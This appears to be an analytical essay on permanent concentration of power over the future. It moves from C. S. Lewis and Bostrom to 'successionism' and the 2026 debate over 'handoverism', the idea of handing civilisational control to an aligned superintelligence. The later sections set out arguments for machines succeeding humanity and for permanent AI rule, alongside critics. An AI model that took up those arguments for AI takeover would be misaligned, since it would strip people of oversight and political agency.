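In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar who wrote the Narnia stories, argued that humanity's power over nature is really a power that some people hold over others, with nature as their tool. He had contraception, schooling and eugenics in mind. He thought this was especially true between generations. Each generation shapes the next, which then resists and changes what it inherits. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later generations would be weaker than it was. They might have wonderful machines, but the earlier generation would have already decided how they would use them. The people making those decisions, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would be a small minority even in their own time.

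This control differs from domination because the Conditioners could be long dead. Nobody has to stand ready to interfere with people who already want what their makers intended. It also differs from ordinary parenting, which is much less precise. Children meet other adults, read other books, and often reject what their parents taught them. Lewis's objection is stronger the more precisely one generation can specify the next. It is fairly weak against today's embryo selection but very strong against designing a population of digital people.

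Lewis added that the Conditioners would have only their own impulses to guide them, because they would have stepped outside all inherited morality to redesign it. This is harder to accept, since learning how to change values doesn't make people lose the ones they grew up with. The argument about power doesn't depend on this claim.

### The size of what is at stake

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) has the best-known estimate of how many lives the future could hold. He took a figure of 10¹³ stars for the supercluster of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that computers built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷:

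10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

On these assumptions, the supercluster could support roughly 10³⁸ human lives in every century. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of losing this future matters more than reaching it quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1 percent of the total. Reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years.

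These numbers matter most to people who think that creating happy lives is good in itself. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who might never exist can agree that the future could be enormous and still deny that an empty galaxy is a loss. A larger future would also make a good singleton better as well as a bad one worse, so size alone is not an objection to central control.

### Four test cases

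We can see more clearly which objections matter most by considering cases that lack some of the usual reasons for worry. Four such cases are a benevolent and competent ruler, a permanent ruler whom humanity picks by lot, a permanent ban on slavery with no ruler, and a population that lives in comfort but has no political say.

| Objection | Benevolent, competent ruler | Ruler picked by lot | Permanent ban on slavery | Comfort without a say |
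|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | Stands | Stands | Fails, if no one can misuse the enforcement | Stands |
| Lack of consent | Stands | Weaker for the living | Weak | Stands |
| Moral error | Weaker | Stands | Weak, except over definitions | Stands |
| Power over descendants | Stands if the ruler designs them | Stands if the ruler designs them | Weak | Depends on who shapes them |
| Scale | May favour the ruler | Adds to the risk | Favours the ban | Depends on how good the lives are |

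A benevolent and competent ruler is the hardest case for anyone who judges by results alone. If "competent" includes knowing what is truly good, the worry about error disappears by definition, and the size of the future becomes a reason to welcome him. The remaining objections are about people's standing. A reader who still feels that something is wrong probably agrees with Pettit, whatever they think of his theory. But the case also assumes knowledge that nobody would have, because real people would have to judge a candidate's benevolence before he took power and could not correct a mistake afterwards.

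Choosing a permanent ruler by lottery would be fair in one respect, since everyone would have the same chance of ruling. If all living people agreed to it beforehand, they could hardly complain that they had not been consulted. Yet few people would want to live under the result. Classical Athens filled most public offices by lot, but officials usually served for only a year and had to account for their conduct afterwards. These limits prevented domination, and they would not apply to a permanent ruler.

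Hardly anybody objects to a permanent ban on slavery, which suggests that permanence alone isn't what disturbs people. The ban takes an option away from future generations, but that option is dominating someone. The ban also seems unlikely to be a moral error, though that depends on how slavery is defined. A ban that covered only humans might permit a vast trade in digital minds that suffer, while one that covered every mind that works without pay might forbid harmless tools. Enforcement is another risk, because an enforcer strong enough to uphold the ban for a million years may be strong enough to do other things. The ban is as harmless as it looks only if the means of enforcing it can't be used for anything else.

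In the last case, people have everything they need except influence. Jakobson cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who compares people in such a world to cattle. A cow can see the farmer but knows nothing of the markets and laws that decide its fate. Ball compares them instead to passengers in a very nice car. Neither comparison proves that comfort is not enough, and many people today take no interest in politics and don't feel wronged. But they could get involved if the government began to harm them, which the people in this case could not do.

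### Whether sharing power improves the outcome

Some people think that even a dictator would probably create an excellent future. Forethought reports that readers of early drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* took this view surprisingly often. They reasoned that a dictator with superintelligent advisers would work out what is truly valuable, come to want it and achieve it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people who think longer will end up agreeing. Two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Most people now want health, wealth and freedom, which help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of these, those who want bliss and those who want satisfied preferences may pursue quite different worlds. If there are no moral truths independent of what people want, there is little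 reason to expect them to agree. If there are such truths, they could be so strange that rulers would not care to act on them.

A ruler might also never ask his advisers whether his aims are right. Politicians usually choose advisers who help them carry out their aims, not ones who tell them their aims are mistaken. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income.

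If rulers can't be relied on to become good, it helps to have more of them. Let p be the chance that any one holder of power has good values and acts on them. The chance that at least one of n holders does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 0.1 percent for one ruler, 2.5 percent for 25 and 63 percent for 1,000. It assumes that the rulers are independent of each other, but members of a clique that seized power together would probably be alike, so the figure for 25 of them may be little higher than for one.

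Even one good holder of power among a thousand can have more than a proportionate effect, because groups that want different things can trade. In Forethought's example, most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all other reachable galaxies, and both would get almost everything they wanted. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they could also use the same resources to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Trade helps much less when each side wants as much as possible of one very specific thing. For example, two people who both value worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

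MacAskill once thought that if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1 percent of its potential. Partly because of these arguments, he now estimates 5 to 10 percent. These are personal judgements, but they show how much he thinks trade could improve the future.

Threats could destroy most of that gain. Suppose that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources. If he pays, he loses what he could have done with them, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Let f be the fraction of all resources that goes into carrying out threats, and let the harm weigh k times as much as the good that the same resources could have done. The future is then worth

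(1 − f) − kf

as a share of what it could have been. With f at 1 percent and k at 100, the total is slightly below zero, even though 99 percent of the resources went to good ends. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats themselves, and so lose more to those who do. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system able to prevent this.

Under majority rule, a majority can ban something that it doesn't much care about but a minority values highly, so the benefit of sharing power depends heavily on the rules under which the holders deal with each other. Sharing power also does more to improve the outcome than to answer the objections about standing, because eight billion people would still live at the mercy of a thousand rulers, even if those rulers traded wisely and produced a very good future.

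MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against grabbing as much power as possible, even if other people's values can't be relied on. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would, by his own standards, improve the future by about one part in a million. He could probably do more good by working on dangers that threaten everyone, if there is any chance that careful thinkers of different kinds tend to agree. This is sound advice for most readers, but it is weakest for the heads of governments and AI companies, who might be able to increase their power much more than a hundredfold.

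### Machines as heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec did not think it would be a loss if machines took over the future. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as the offspring of human culture. They would carry on what people had learned and valued, and their creators would eventually fade away, as elderly parents do. He gave more weight to passing on knowledge than to passing on genes.

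Lewis's objection hardly applies to this view, because parents who let their children go give up power over them. The people trying to control what comes later are those who insist that biological humans must rule forever. Consent is more of a problem for Moravec. Couples choose to have children and usually expect to live alongside them, whereas a few engineers would be choosing successors for the whole species.

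Later writers have been blunter. Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man" describes humans as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that Elon Musk, who first became interested in AI partly to oppose this sort of thinking, now speaks of humanity in the same terms. The critic Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the usual name for such views, successionism, hides a more common view. Many people in Silicon Valley reject machine successors but want "posthumans", altered versions of themselves, to replace the present species, and the difference may matter little to people who are never altered.

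*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future without recognisably human values would seem empty, with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor". Supporters of both views want to avoid an obvious AI catastrophe but disagree about what should come next. The thread suggests they might compromise. For example, successors could have distant galaxies while humans kept this one, if the successors could be trusted to leave it alone.

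### The argument over a handover in late 2026

In autumn 2026 a milder proposal drew more attention. The essayist Scott Alexander distinguished successionism from "handoverism", the view that humans should keep putting their own interests first but may serve them best by giving control to aligned AI (Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*). In his favourite version, people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

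Handing control to an aligned AI is a natural conclusion for anyone who accepts the case for a good singleton. Competition could also leave people with no control over their future, and an aligned AI would at least be trying to help. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that such an AI might slow progress within weeks of taking over, because it would see how dangerous the pace was. An AI that kept learning might also correct moral errors. But a handover is domination in Pettit's sense unless people can take control back, and if they can, it is closer to delegation.

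Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, brought the idea to a wider public on 11 November. An engineer at a leading AI company had told her that he did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and how most of humanity would get to consent. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) also reports her argument that a permanent transfer could deprive later generations of their own choices.

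Ball rejects this resignation, which he calls a "silent consensus" because people in the industry seldom state it openly. He argues that humans should stay in charge because they built civilisation and are the stewards of what their ancestors left them. But he acknowledges that machines which have read nearly everything people ever wrote may in some sense be heirs too. His claim that a citizen's standing doesn't depend on being clever is more persuasive, because it needs no theory about who inherits the past.

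In November, Alexandr Wang of Meta also spoke out against handing society over to superintelligence. He called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely, and said the industry would have to act very differently to leave people with more power over their lives (TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). The statistician Will Fithian agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang had neither offered to stop or slow Meta's work nor asked the government to intervene. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China. Common Dreams, which collected the reactions, also quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denied that superintelligence was coming and said the danger was "technofascists", not software. Senator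 Bernie Sanders repeated his call for a ban, which he and Representative Greg Casar had proposed in a September bill.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies know a handover is unwelcome but have nothing better to offer. He considers every alternative he has seen worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. Delaying it is a partial version of that exception. In July, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project proposed putting superintelligence off until 2040 so that the world could prepare (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Yet Teslo considers the same proposal, *AI 2040*, the most concrete account so far of how a handover might go, so a delay doesn't settle what to do with the extra time.

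### Doubts about arguing from the far future

Other dissenters think the whole discussion is too speculative to guide action, partly because enormous stakes can make even tiny probabilities decisive. An action with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁸ lives saves 10¹⁸ on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. By this reasoning, almost any story about the far future, however flimsy, outweighs almost any present need. Yet nobody can measure a probability that small, or distinguish it from an equally small chance that the same action does harm.

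That is a strong reason not to base decisions on the size of the future alone, but a much weaker reason to ignore dangers that may be fairly likely within a few decades. It also does not answer objections based on domination and consent, since a group that took permanent control of one country would wrong the people living there even if nobody ever left Earth.

Others dispute the forecasts. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically as people and AI work together. He thinks treating AI as a normal technology is useful unless some sharp break occurs, and he worries that people who expect machines to replace them will hurry to get rich instead of learning skills. He is writing about work rather than control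 over galaxies, but if he is right about the pace, institutions will have time to adjust, and today's decisions will matter less to the far future than the argument about superintelligence implies.

### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that most people would not choose the future that the builders of AI expect. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute ran in autumn 2025, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign, published a survey in April 2025 in which 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next twenty years, compared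 with 56 percent of AI experts. But similar shares of both groups, 55 percent of the public and 57 percent of the experts, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

These polls cover one country and predate the events of 2026. They also measure attitudes to AI in general, and people who want more say over the AI in their daily lives may never have thought about who should govern other galaxies. The only source on opinion among insiders is Teslo's estimate, reported by Parekh, that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies, and a larger share of those in core roles inside them, accept some form of handover. Teslo based this on a few weeks of conversations, and accepting a handover can mean anything from welcoming it to seeing no way to avoid it.
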